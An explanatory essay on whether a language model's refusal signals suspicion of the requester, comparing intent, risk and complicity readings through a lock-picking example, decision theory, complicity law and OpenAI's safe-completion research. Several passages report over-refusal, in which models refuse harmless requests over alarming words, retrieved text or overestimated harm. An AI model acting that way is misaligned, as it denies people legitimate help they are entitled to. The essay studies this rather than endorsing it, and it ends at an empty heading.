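# Does a language model's refusal mean it thinks the requester is malicious?

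## What are the two readings of a refusal?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. Their developers train them to do this, mainly so that the models don't help people hurt themselves or others. Someone whose request is refused may take it as an accusation. Whether they should depends on why the model refused, which is often unclear from the reply.

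Suppose a person asks how to open a lock without its key, and the model answers that it can't assist with that request. The person could be a tenant who has lost a key, a hobbyist or a burglar, and the answer doesn't show which of these the model assumed, if any. Refusals without a reason are not rare. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies refusals, counted 144 of them from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of those were identical. The study also found that newer models give a reason more often.

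A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request because it judges that it should not help, rather than because it cannot. Both reasons can apply to the same response. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models in conversation with models that act through software tools, therefore reports capability limits separately, along with their overlap with refusals. Partial refusals are harder to spot. The human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count a response as a refusal if it withheld the core of what the user wanted, even if it looked helpful.

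Some refusals have nothing to do with harm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lets businesses that build on Claude restrict it to their own subject. A furniture shop's assistant might then turn away the lock question because it isn't about furniture. The dispute over what a refusal means concerns cases where the model declines because something about the request seems wrong or dangerous.

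### Belief and motive

On the intent reading, a model refuses because it infers that this requester means harm. It took the person asking about the lock for a burglar, or thought this likely enough to pass its refusal threshold, the lowest probability of malicious intent at which refusing is better than helping. Anthropic's document includes an example that fits this reading. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife to a user who asks, but should decline to give the same instructions to a user who says they want the knife to kill their sister.

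The rival view, the intent-independent reading, is that a refusal does not depend on the model inferring that the requester is malicious. Its two versions differ on what the refusal depends on instead.

On the risk reading, the model refuses because of what the content could do in anyone's hands, whatever this requester intends. The model may be nearly sure that it is talking to a locked-out tenant and still withhold a trick that opens a lock found on a million front doors. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the far higher stakes of chemical and biological weapons, where Claude should withhold real help even from a user who probably wants it for a legitimate purpose such as vaccine research. Anthropic also suggests that when Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, it can acknowledge that the user is likely not malicious, which explicitly denies the intent reading.

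On the complicity reading, the model refuses because it is unwilling to take part in a wrong, even if its help would change little. Suppose a dozen videos already show how to open the lock. Refusing then protects almost nobody, but the model may still decline to be the one who explains it. Anthropic uses locksmiths to make a related point. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks in, though both may have acted wrongly. The difference is how directly each is involved in the burglary, which would not matter if only the size of the loss counted. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic discusses a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, and objects that answering without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find the information elsewhere.

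These readings can hold together. The intent reading concerns a belief about the requester, while the risk and complicity readings concern a motive for declining, and a model can have the belief and act on the other motive. A human locksmith might privately think a caller is a thief and turn him away under a rule that applies to every caller. The suspicion is real and does no work, since an honest caller would have got the same answer. So the intent reading needs two things to be true: the model must hold the belief, and the refusal must depend on it. ("Belief" here means only an estimate inside the model that can affect what it does. Whether there is anything more to it is a separate matter.)

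The difference matters in practice when the requester is another AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own and may ask other agents for help. If agents refuse because they infer malice, a refused agent has evidence that the other agent considers it hostile. If they refuse to avoid risk or complicity, the refused agent has learned something about the request or the other agent's scruples, and would be wrong to take offence or retaliate.

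### How models learn to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example requests with the replies they want, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Developers can use written principles at either stage. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and rank responses.

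*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional refusal training as treating each prompt as safe or unsafe and teaching the model to comply fully or decline outright. The OpenAI team proposed scoring the reply instead. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ measures how helpful the reply is and $s$ measures how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one scores low. The model therefore does best by giving whatever part of the help is safe, or by declining with a reason and a useful alternative. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.

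The team was thinking of dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and the lock question is an example. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a plain-language account of the same work, uses a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone preparing a holiday display or building a bomb.

Two prompts from the research paper show how hard such cases are to interpret. Both asked for the same technical details of a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic material, in slightly different words. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered one in full and refused the other. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the intent that the wording implied. But the reasoning they print from o3 before its refusal is about instructions for using an explosive device and a policy against giving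 them, with no guess at what the user wants to do. o3 could have refused because the wording made the user's intent seem worse, or because it made the content look more like something on a forbidden list.

Training of this kind also produces over-refusal, where a model refuses a request it should have answered. For instance, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but contains an alarming verb. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a test of 580 prompts that includes harmless prompts with risky-looking words and unsafe prompts for comparison. A developer can always reduce over-refusal by making a model refuse less, but the model may then also help people it should have turned away, so any remedy has to handle both harmless and harmful requests well. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports a method that adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes. On average,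 the method cut refusals of harmless queries by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

A model can refuse a harmless request without suspecting the user. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studied systems that fetch documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. Harmful text in those documents could trigger a refusal even when the question was benign. The model may have blamed the user for text the user hadn't written, but a simpler explanation is that it reacted to the text itself.

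### Three tests

Single refusals like these are weak evidence for either reading, so it is more useful to change one thing at a time and compare the responses. The table shows what each reading, taken alone, predicts for three such changes.

| Test | Intent reading | Risk reading | Complicity reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's evident intent changes and the request stays fixed | Refusals increase as the intent looks worse | No change | Refusals increase once helping would plainly assist a wrong |
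| The danger of the request changes and the intent stays benign | No change, with few refusals at any level of danger | Refusals increase with the danger | Refusals may increase, since the possible wrong is graver |
| The requester states a harmful aim but asks for something harmless | The model refuses | The model helps | The model refuses if its help would serve the aim, and otherwise helps |

In the lock case, an experimenter could vary intent by sending the same question first from an apprentice locksmith and then from someone who mentions that the neighbours are on holiday. The experimenter could vary danger by having the apprentice ask about a diary padlock and then about a hospital's drug cabinet. For the last test, someone who says they are a burglar could ask what time it gets dark.

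If a model refuses more often as requests become more dangerous, even though the requester is plainly benign, the intent reading cannot explain the increase. The risk reading also fails if a model refuses to tell a burglar when the sun sets, since that information is harmless no matter who has it. Yuan and colleagues describe an OpenAI policy that calls for this second kind of refusal. Under the policy, a user who says "I want to blow up this building" should get a courteous refusal even if the information requested is high-level and otherwise allowed.

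If a model refuses more often when the requester looks worse, that counts against the risk reading as a complete account. It doesn't distinguish intent from complicity, because a model that will not take part in a wrong must first notice that there is one. To distinguish them, the burglar could ask for a pancake recipe. Helping with pancakes is no part of a burglary, so complicity gives no reason to refuse, but a model that declines because it thinks the person means harm might refuse this too. Anthropic leaves some room for that by allowing Claude to stay more wary for the rest of a conversation after a user has mentioned killing a sister, even if the user asks for something else. One could also vary how freely available the information is. If the model still refuses when the information is available everywhere, the refusal is hard to explain by risk, but complicity explains it easily.

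A model may well not fit either reading alone. If its refusals depend on both who seems to be asking and how dangerous the answer is, the sensible question is how much intent and risk each contribute.

All of this assumes that an experimenter can change one thing at a time. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts collected separately don't allow this, because malicious prompts may be more technical than benign ones or concern different subjects, and the model may be reacting to those differences. Its benchmark has 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, with the subject, type of help and level of detail held as constant as possible. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version, to check whether small changes of wording alter the result.

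Matching helps most with the test of intent. The test of danger is harder, because a dangerous request is itself evidence about the person making it. Someone who wants detailed steps for producing a toxic gas looks more suspicious than someone who asks which cleaning products not to mix. An experimenter can add a reassuring job title, but the model usually can't verify it and may give it little weight. If the model then refuses the more dangerous request more often, its behaviour alone won't always show whether the cause is the danger or remaining suspicion of the requester.

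### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Some patterns in the activations, called directions, track a single property, such as harmfulness. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. In the lock case, a probe might show that the model represents the requester as malicious, but it would not show whether the refusal depended on that representation. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

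In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations separately over 32 prompts it ought to decline and 32 it ought to answer. They used the difference between the two averages as a refusal direction, $r$. If $x$ stands for the activations at some point in the text, steering replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the direction by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$.

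They repeated this for eleven sets of prompts, ranging from requests for help with crime to questions too vague to answer. The resulting directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more on both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

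Making a model refuse by steering it along a refusal direction reveals little about why it refuses without steering. Testing the intent reading requires a direction that tracks the model's belief about the requester's intent. If steering along that direction changes whether the model refuses, while its estimate of the content's danger stays the same, then the belief about intent contributes to the refusal. If a probe finds that the model suspects the requester, but steering that belief doesn't change whether it refuses, then the model would have refused anyone who made the request.

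## Can it make sense to refuse someone you think is harmless?

Whether a refusal that anyone would have received is reasonable depends on what else is at stake. It can look unreasonable when the person asking is probably harmless. For example, if a locksmith is nearly sure that a caller is a locked-out tenant, turning the caller away seems to hurt them for no benefit. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, helps to work out when such a refusal is reasonable.

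### The refusal threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the requester has malicious intent, $B$ the benefit of helping a benign requester, and $H$ the average harm added by helping a malicious one. A burglar who would have got in without the help contributes nothing to $H$, however much he steals. The average includes malicious requesters who never carry out their plans, and they may be the majority. If one in a thousand malicious requesters would use the answer to cause a loss ten million times as large as $B$, and the rest would do nothing, then $H$ is 10,000 times $B$.

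Two more quantities represent other reasons to refuse. $K$ is the weight the refuser puts on having taken part in the harm, and it applies only if the requester turns out to be malicious. $A$ is the refuser's aversion to the content itself, so it applies whoever asks.

Count refusing as zero. Helping gains $B$ with probability $1-p$, loses $H+K$ with probability $p$, and costs $A$ either way. Refusing is therefore better when

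$$p(H+K) + A > (1-p)B.$$

Moving everything that contains $p$ to one side gives $p(B+H+K) > B-A$, so the refusal threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{B-A}{B+H+K}.$$

In the simplest case, the refuser has no aversion and puts no weight on complicity ($K=A=0$). We measure everything in units of the benefit, so $B=1$. If the harm is as large as the benefit, then $H=1$ and the threshold is one half. The refuser should then turn away only people who are more likely than not to be malicious, so a refusal does amount to an accusation.

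Now let $H$ be 9,999, which lowers the threshold to one in 10,000. If the refuser is 99.9% sure that the requester is harmless, the expected benefit of helping is 0.999 and the expected harm is 9.999. Refusing is therefore better, even though the refuser thinks the requester is almost certainly harmless.

The table gives the threshold for some other values, all with $B=1$.

| $H$ | $K$ | $A$ | Refusal threshold | A case it might describe |
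|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | An ordinary lock, and a refuser who counts only the damage |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0 | 1/10,000 | A trick that opens a very large number of locks |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | An ordinary lock, and a refuser who also minds taking part |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 1/10 | A method that a dozen videos already show |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/4 | An ordinary lock, and a refuser who dislikes the subject |
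| 1 | 0 | 2 | None | A refuser who dislikes the subject more than they value helping |

In the last row, $A$ exceeds $B$, which makes the threshold negative. The refuser therefore declines even at $p=0$, when they are certain the requester means no harm. No value of $K$, however large, can produce this result, because increasing $K$ only moves the threshold closer to zero, and someone certain that the requester is benign still helps.

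A refusal may come from plain distaste, as with a writer who won't describe torture for any client. It can also rest on harms that don't depend on what the requester wants. An honest requester might have an accident, or put the answer where others can find it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers an inventor who designs a weapon because an aggressor is about to destroy her country. That use may well be justified, but the design lasts, and once it is out of her control, other people can use it for unjustified ends. She could have a reason to keep the design to herself even if she trusted her own side completely.

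The formula compares full help with no help, but a partial answer is often possible. Suppose $p$ is one in 1,000 and $H$ is 9,999, so that full help has an expected value of about −9. A general account of how the lock works might give the benign requester 0.6 of the benefit and enable a malicious one to do only 100 units of harm. Its expected value is $0.999 \times 0.6 - 0.001 \times 100$, or about 0.5, which is better than either full help or outright refusal. This is the argument for the partial answers that OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards.

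Mistakes about $H$ also have serious consequences when thresholds are low. Suppose the true harm is 999, so the right threshold is one in 1,000, but the refuser believes the harm is 9,999 and uses a threshold of one in 10,000. If one requester in 2,000 is malicious, helping has an expected benefit of about 1 and an expected harm of about 0.5, but the refuser turns everyone away. The refuser suspects almost nobody and over-refuses because they overestimate how harmful the content is.

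### This requester or everyone who asks

So far $p$ could mean either a judgement of this person, based on what they have said and how they said it, or the share of ill-intentioned people among all who send such a request. The two numbers are the same if the refuser knows nothing about the person beyond the request.

The share of senders who are malicious can differ from $p$, the probability that this requester is malicious, once there is evidence about the requester. Suppose one sender in 1,000 is malicious, which is odds of 1 to 999, and this requester adds an explanation that honest people give ten times as often as malicious ones. The odds drop to 1 to 9,990, and $p$ to just over one in 10,000. With the threshold at one in 10,000, refusing is still barely better, but a slightly more convincing explanation would make it better to help. Someone who decides by the share alone would ignore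 the explanation.

There can be good reasons to ignore evidence that someone is harmless. Explanations are easy to copy. If burglars learn that a certain story works, they will tell it too, and it will no longer distinguish them from tenants. Also, someone who gets the same request many times and can't check who is sending it is in effect choosing one answer for all the senders. Suppose 10,000 people ask, one of them is malicious, and $H$ is 9,999. Helping them all does 9,999 units of good and 9,999 of harm, which cancel out. If two are malicious, the good is 9,998 and the harm is 19,998, so it is better to refuse everyone, and the refuser can do so without forming an opinion of any of them. Similarly, a shop can limit every customer to two packets of painkillers without suspecting the ones who just have a headache.

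A language model is often in this position, and Anthropic's instruction to withhold weapons help even from a probable vaccine researcher is consistent with it. A refusal based on the share fits the risk reading, since it depends on what would happen if the answer went to whoever asks. A refusal based on a personal estimate of one in 1,000 is harder to classify. It depends on an estimate of this requester's intent, as the intent reading requires, but few people would say that judging someone almost certainly harmless means thinking they are malicious. Better evidence of good intentions might change the personal estimate, but it won't change a policy based on the share.

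### Taking part without making a difference

Someone who cares only about damage will set $K$ to zero. We can test whether that is right by looking for a case where $H$ is zero and there still seems to be a reason to refuse.

The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* sets out a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the job will still exist if George refuses it. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’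 “Against Utilitarianism”* notes that Williams thought utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results, would imply that George should take the job.

George knows what the laboratory is for, so $p$ is 1. Somebody else will do the research if he doesn't, so $H$ is zero. If the other candidate were more enthusiastic, $H$ would be negative, because George would slow the work down by taking the job. His salary, $S$, helps his family whether or not the research is wrong, so it has to be counted separately from $B$. George should refuse only if $K+A$ is greater than $S$. Anyone who thinks George has some reason to refuse, even one that his children's needs outweigh, thinks that $K$ or $A$ is above zero. Offering him the same chemistry in a laboratory that makes antidotes could show which. If he accepts, he objected to taking part in chemical warfare, and if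 he refuses again, he objected to the chemistry.

The older chemist's argument is a common excuse. Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). Much of the paper shows that $H$ is zero less often than people think. In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they begin to have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit has done any noticeable harm, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. In the lock case, one more explanation might make burglary only slightly easier, but $H$ would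 still be greater than zero.

Refusing can also have side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons work may do something more useful instead, or make the work less respectable among colleagues. These are ordinary consequences and belong on the same side of the calculation as $H$. Glover admits that they won't settle every case. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, someone very like George, they might favour taking the job.

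$K$ is what is left after all the consequences have been counted. Glover calls the idea behind it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover is sceptical of the principle because other people may lose out so that the refuser can keep clean hands. The fourth row of the table is an example, with $H=0$ and $K=9$, which puts the threshold at one in ten. Suppose a hundred people ask about the lock and twenty are burglars. The refuser turns all of them away. The eighty honest people lose the benefit, and the twenty burglars learn from a video instead, so the refusals don't prevent any burglaries.

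Williams's reply is that a person's revulsion at an act expresses the thought that the act is wrong, and that someone who treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other things loses their integrity. Glover answers that people can reflect on a moral feeling, decide that it was exaggerated, and keep their integrity. He also warns against confusing admiration for a person with approval of what they do. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and will release nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor said he simply couldn't do it, Glover would think a fine trait had too strong a hold on him. Glover would think him self-absorbed, though, if he said he was letting nineteen more people die to preserve his integrity.

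This is a good argument against a very large $K$, but a weaker one against having any $K$ at all. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to a wrong is wrong in itself but can still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. On that view, enough benefit can outweigh $K$.

Setting $K$ to zero also gives a strange result in some cases. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) imagines a villain who asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds give, and the total is far more than the assassin charges, so no single donation was needed. If each donor is responsible only for the difference their donation made, no donor is responsible for the murder. The philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from the same difficulty. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that people ordinarily assume they are accountable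 for a harm only if they made a difference to it, yet groups do terrible things to which no single member made a difference.

The legal philosopher John Gardner tried to explain what such people have done wrong while keeping causation in the explanation. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) gives the example of someone who lends tools to a housebreaker who could have got in without them. The lender has still contributed to the burglary, because the housebreaker used the tools. Gardner says much the same about the arms dealer who pleads that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer still has to justify their own sales. Preventing worse sales by others could justify them, but only if that was why the dealer made them, so a dealer who sells for profit can't use this defence.

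### Does complicity need a belief about the other person?

George and the donors all knew what they were contributing to. Someone who answers a stranger's question about a lock usually doesn't know how the answer will be used, so whether they are complicit depends on what complicity requires a helper to know or want.

Lawyers have long disagreed about what an accomplice must intend or know, and Bazargan-Forward finds no consensus. In 1938 the American judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must intend the crime to succeed. Others think knowing that the help will enable the crime is enough. Experts differ even on which test American states apply. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, says the knowledge test is apparently a minority position in the United States. Stewart (2014), in *Complicity*, cites a later survey in which only three of the fifty states required an accomplice to want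 the crime itself.

If Hand's test were also the moral one, complicity would almost never be a reason to turn a stranger away. A locksmith who answers a caller's question doesn't want a burglary, however suspicious the caller sounds, so $K$ would be zero for him and for every other indifferent helper. Kutz's account raises a similar problem. He bases complicity on participatory intentions, which are intentions to play a part in what a group is doing. That covers the donors to the assassination fund, but a locksmith on the telephone has joined no project with the caller. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding Kutz's principle to fill gaps of this sort, so that knowing participation can be enough for blame.

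Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared purpose either. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how blameworthy an accomplice is:

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP).$$

$BF$ is the badness of the main wrong, $CF$ the size of the contribution, and $SP$ the degree to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. $RF$ is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. A locksmith who knowingly teaches a burglar but has no interest in the burglary has an $SP$ of zero, and can still be to blame through the first half of the formula. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is not to blame, because their $RF$ is zero. Actual knowledge isn't always necessary. *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, a blog post by georgia15, quotes Lepora and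 Goodin's minimum condition, which a helper also meets if they "could and should have known" that they might be contributing to a wrong.

Stewart points out that nobody can know for certain what another person will do, so a court that requires knowledge must be requiring a high enough probability, and it is tempting to lower that threshold. In a well-known English case, Bainbridge bought oxygen-cutting equipment for someone who later used it to break into a bank. Bainbridge said he had suspected something illegal but didn't know what. The court held that to be guilty, he had to know what type of crime was planned, but not which bank or when.

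If complicity depends on how likely a wrong is, the simplest way to include it in the decision rule is to multiply $K$ by $p$, as the threshold formula does. The argument for this is that complicity requires a wrong. Gardner holds that an attempt to help with a crime that never takes place is only an attempt. If the caller was a tenant, there was no burglary for the locksmith to be complicit in, even if the locksmith feared there would be.

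This limits which refusals complicity can explain. Suppose $p$ is one in 1,000 and $H$ and $A$ are zero. Refusing is then better only if $K$ is more than 999 times $B$. Someone who thinks a requester is almost certainly harmless, and refuses purely to avoid complicity, must mind taking part in a wrong about a thousand times as much as they value helping.

But taking a risk can be wrong even if nothing comes of it. Kadish describes a man who is ill in bed and needs some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to someone he knows to be a career burglar and asks him to fetch them. He doesn't want a theft, but he knows he has made one possible. The burglar later comes back and steals the cash. Even if the burglar hadn't, the man would still have been reckless with his employer's money. Stewart reports that Kutz and several other scholars would rebuild the law of complicity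 along these lines, so that a bank clerk who sold a robber the vault code would be guilty even if the robber never used it.

On this view, part of the wrong of complicity occurs at the moment of helping, so multiplying it by $p$ understates it. Suppose a risk counts as reckless once $p$ reaches one in ten, and taking a reckless risk subtracts 1 unit from the value of helping, whatever happens next. With $B=H=1$, helping at $p=0.1$ is worth $0.9-0.1-1=-0.2$, so refusing is better from one in ten upwards. If the refuser instead multiplies a $K$ of 1 by $p$, the threshold is one in three. Recklessness can therefore justify refusing someone who is 85% likely to be honest, which multiplying $K$ by $p$ can't do.

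Some belief is still needed. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which Kadish uses, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and at $p=0$ there is no risk to disregard. Suspicion isn't always enough, either. The English lawyer Glanville Williams thought it absurd to make a taxi driver an accomplice for suspecting that a passenger was on a criminal errand. Kadish agrees about mere suspicion, but not about a driver who is conscious of a risk so great that no law-abiding person would ignore it. Whether a risk is unjustifiable also depends on $H$ and $B$. Helping a tenant get home is probably worth a one in 1,000 chance of a burglary, but probably not the same chance of a mass poisoning.

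But the belief doesn't have to be about the person asking. Kadish mentions a police officer who leaves a loaded gun in a schoolyard. The officer is reckless because somebody may pick the gun up, though he has no view of any particular child. Kadish notes that New York's offence of criminal facilitation wouldn't cover this, because it applies only to someone who helps a person while "believing it probable" that the person intends a crime, and only if the help contributes to a felony. Morally, the officer's conduct seems no better because he suspects no one in particular. Giving the same dangerous answer to everyone who asks is similar, and the $p$ that matters for complicity there is the share of bad senders.

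American courts have recently been unwilling to find complicity on that basis. In 2025 Mexico lost a case against gun manufacturers whose weapons reached traffickers through dealers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's view that a manufacturer isn't an accomplice to every independent retailer it fails to make obey the law. In March 2026 the Court overturned a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox, whose customers had pirated music. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, which means encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Faegre Drinker (2026) quotes the Court's opinion, which says "mere knowledge" that people will misuse a service is not enough. McCarter & English's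 *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* reports that two justices agreed with the result but warned that the Court may have limited liability too much.

These rulings settle whom a court may hold liable, not whom it is reasonable to refuse. Kadish thinks the law insists on intention mostly because of an individualist belief that people are responsible for their own actions, which he finds deeply rooted and hard to defend. He also attributes it partly to a worry that people couldn't go about their ordinary business if they had to answer for everyone they dealt with. Ordinary moral judgement may be stricter than the law. Stewart describes a survey in which members of the public assigned punishment to accomplices who had only known of the crime, or had only been reckless about it. And the worry about ordinary business doesn't apply to someone deciding whether to help.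 A locksmith who cancels a lockpicking class because one pupil in fifty may be a burglar deprives the other forty-nine of a lesson, but isn't holding anyone liable.

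## What reasons for refusing do developers train into models?

Developers write down in advance what counts as a reason to refuse, then reward the model for replies that fit. OpenAI says that until 2025 it mostly trained its models to judge whether a prompt was acceptable, and that it now mostly trains them to judge whether their reply would be acceptable. This makes its official reason for refusing more about the risk of answering, though it has kept some rules that depend on what the requester wants.

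### Judging the prompt

OpenAI's older policy on illicit behaviour required models to refuse outright any prompt that asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. Yuan and colleagues think this policy suited early models such as the original GPT-4, which answered without reasoning first.

They describe the result as a refusal boundary that depends on the user's intent. But a model can only judge intent from what the user writes, so the method works best on people who are open about wanting to do harm. Someone with the same aim who words the question innocently may get a complete answer, while a student whose subject sounds alarming may get nothing. Policy writers could move the boundary, but reducing one kind of mistake would increase the other. A ban on virology questions, for example, would prevent some dangerous answers but also turn away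 every virology student.

Their main example is the pair of prompts about igniting a pyrotechnic material, where o3 answered one and refused the other. Neither prompt states a harmful purpose. The one o3 refused begins with "Tell me how to", while the one it answered reads like an engineering exercise, and o3's reasoning before its full answer describes the task as a technical calculation. If o3 was following a policy against anything that resembles a request for instructions, that difference in form might have been enough to cause the refusal. So the pair is better evidence that o3's refusals depended on wording than that they depended on a belief about the user.

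### Judging the reply

Safe-completion training builds on an earlier method called deliberative alignment. In the supervised stage, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then train a new model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt.

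With deliberative alignment, the model had to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives it three options. It can answer harmless requests directly. If the content is restricted but not forbidden, it can give general guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it politely declines, gives a short reason, and suggests alternatives.

The reinforcement learning stage uses the reward $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy. A well-explained refusal can also count as helpful. Suppose someone asks how to get past a common lock, and the policy restricts step-by-step instructions. The rewards might look like this, with invented scores.

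| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with a reason and advice on finding a locksmith | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A general account of how the lock works, with the same advice | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The general account scores highest, even though it strays slightly from the policy. If the subject were so dangerous that even a general account scored zero for safety, the explained refusal would score highest. Because OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, a perfectly helpful but completely unsafe reply scores zero. If OpenAI added them instead, that reply would score 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

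OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind $s$. The test for illicit behaviour is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and new ideas can all do this. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted help with stealing a car. This test is close to $H$ in the decision rule, the harm that helping adds, and as a training aim it is very nearly the same as the risk reading.

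Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the fireworks prompt that o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, saying they could enable harmful or unsafe use. It referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data in case they were working on a licensed display, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. Before replying, it reasoned about how actionable the details would be. The comparison covers only that prompt, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would treat both wordings alike.

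Anthropic had already done something similar. Yuan and colleagues note that it reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer replies that were both within policy and more helpful.

### What OpenAI measured

The team trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is more realistic but less controlled, since the models differ in much more than their safety training.

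The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related messages from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders marked each reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious based on their text alone.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. One would expect the gain on dual-use prompts if refusal-trained models had been fully helping whenever a prompt looked innocent enough.

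The controlled model's safe replies to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over a point on the four-point scale. The model could have gained this much by explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives, without giving malicious users more of what they wanted. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that teaches the user about the danger scores 2, and a reply with useful alternatives can score 3.

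The team also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and judged for themselves what was safe.

| | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

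The remaining unsafe replies were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. However, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

These are good results for the method, but they don't show how much either model's refusals depended on intent. The benign, dual-use and malicious prompts were different messages from different people, so they differed in content as well as intent.

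### What the reward leaves open

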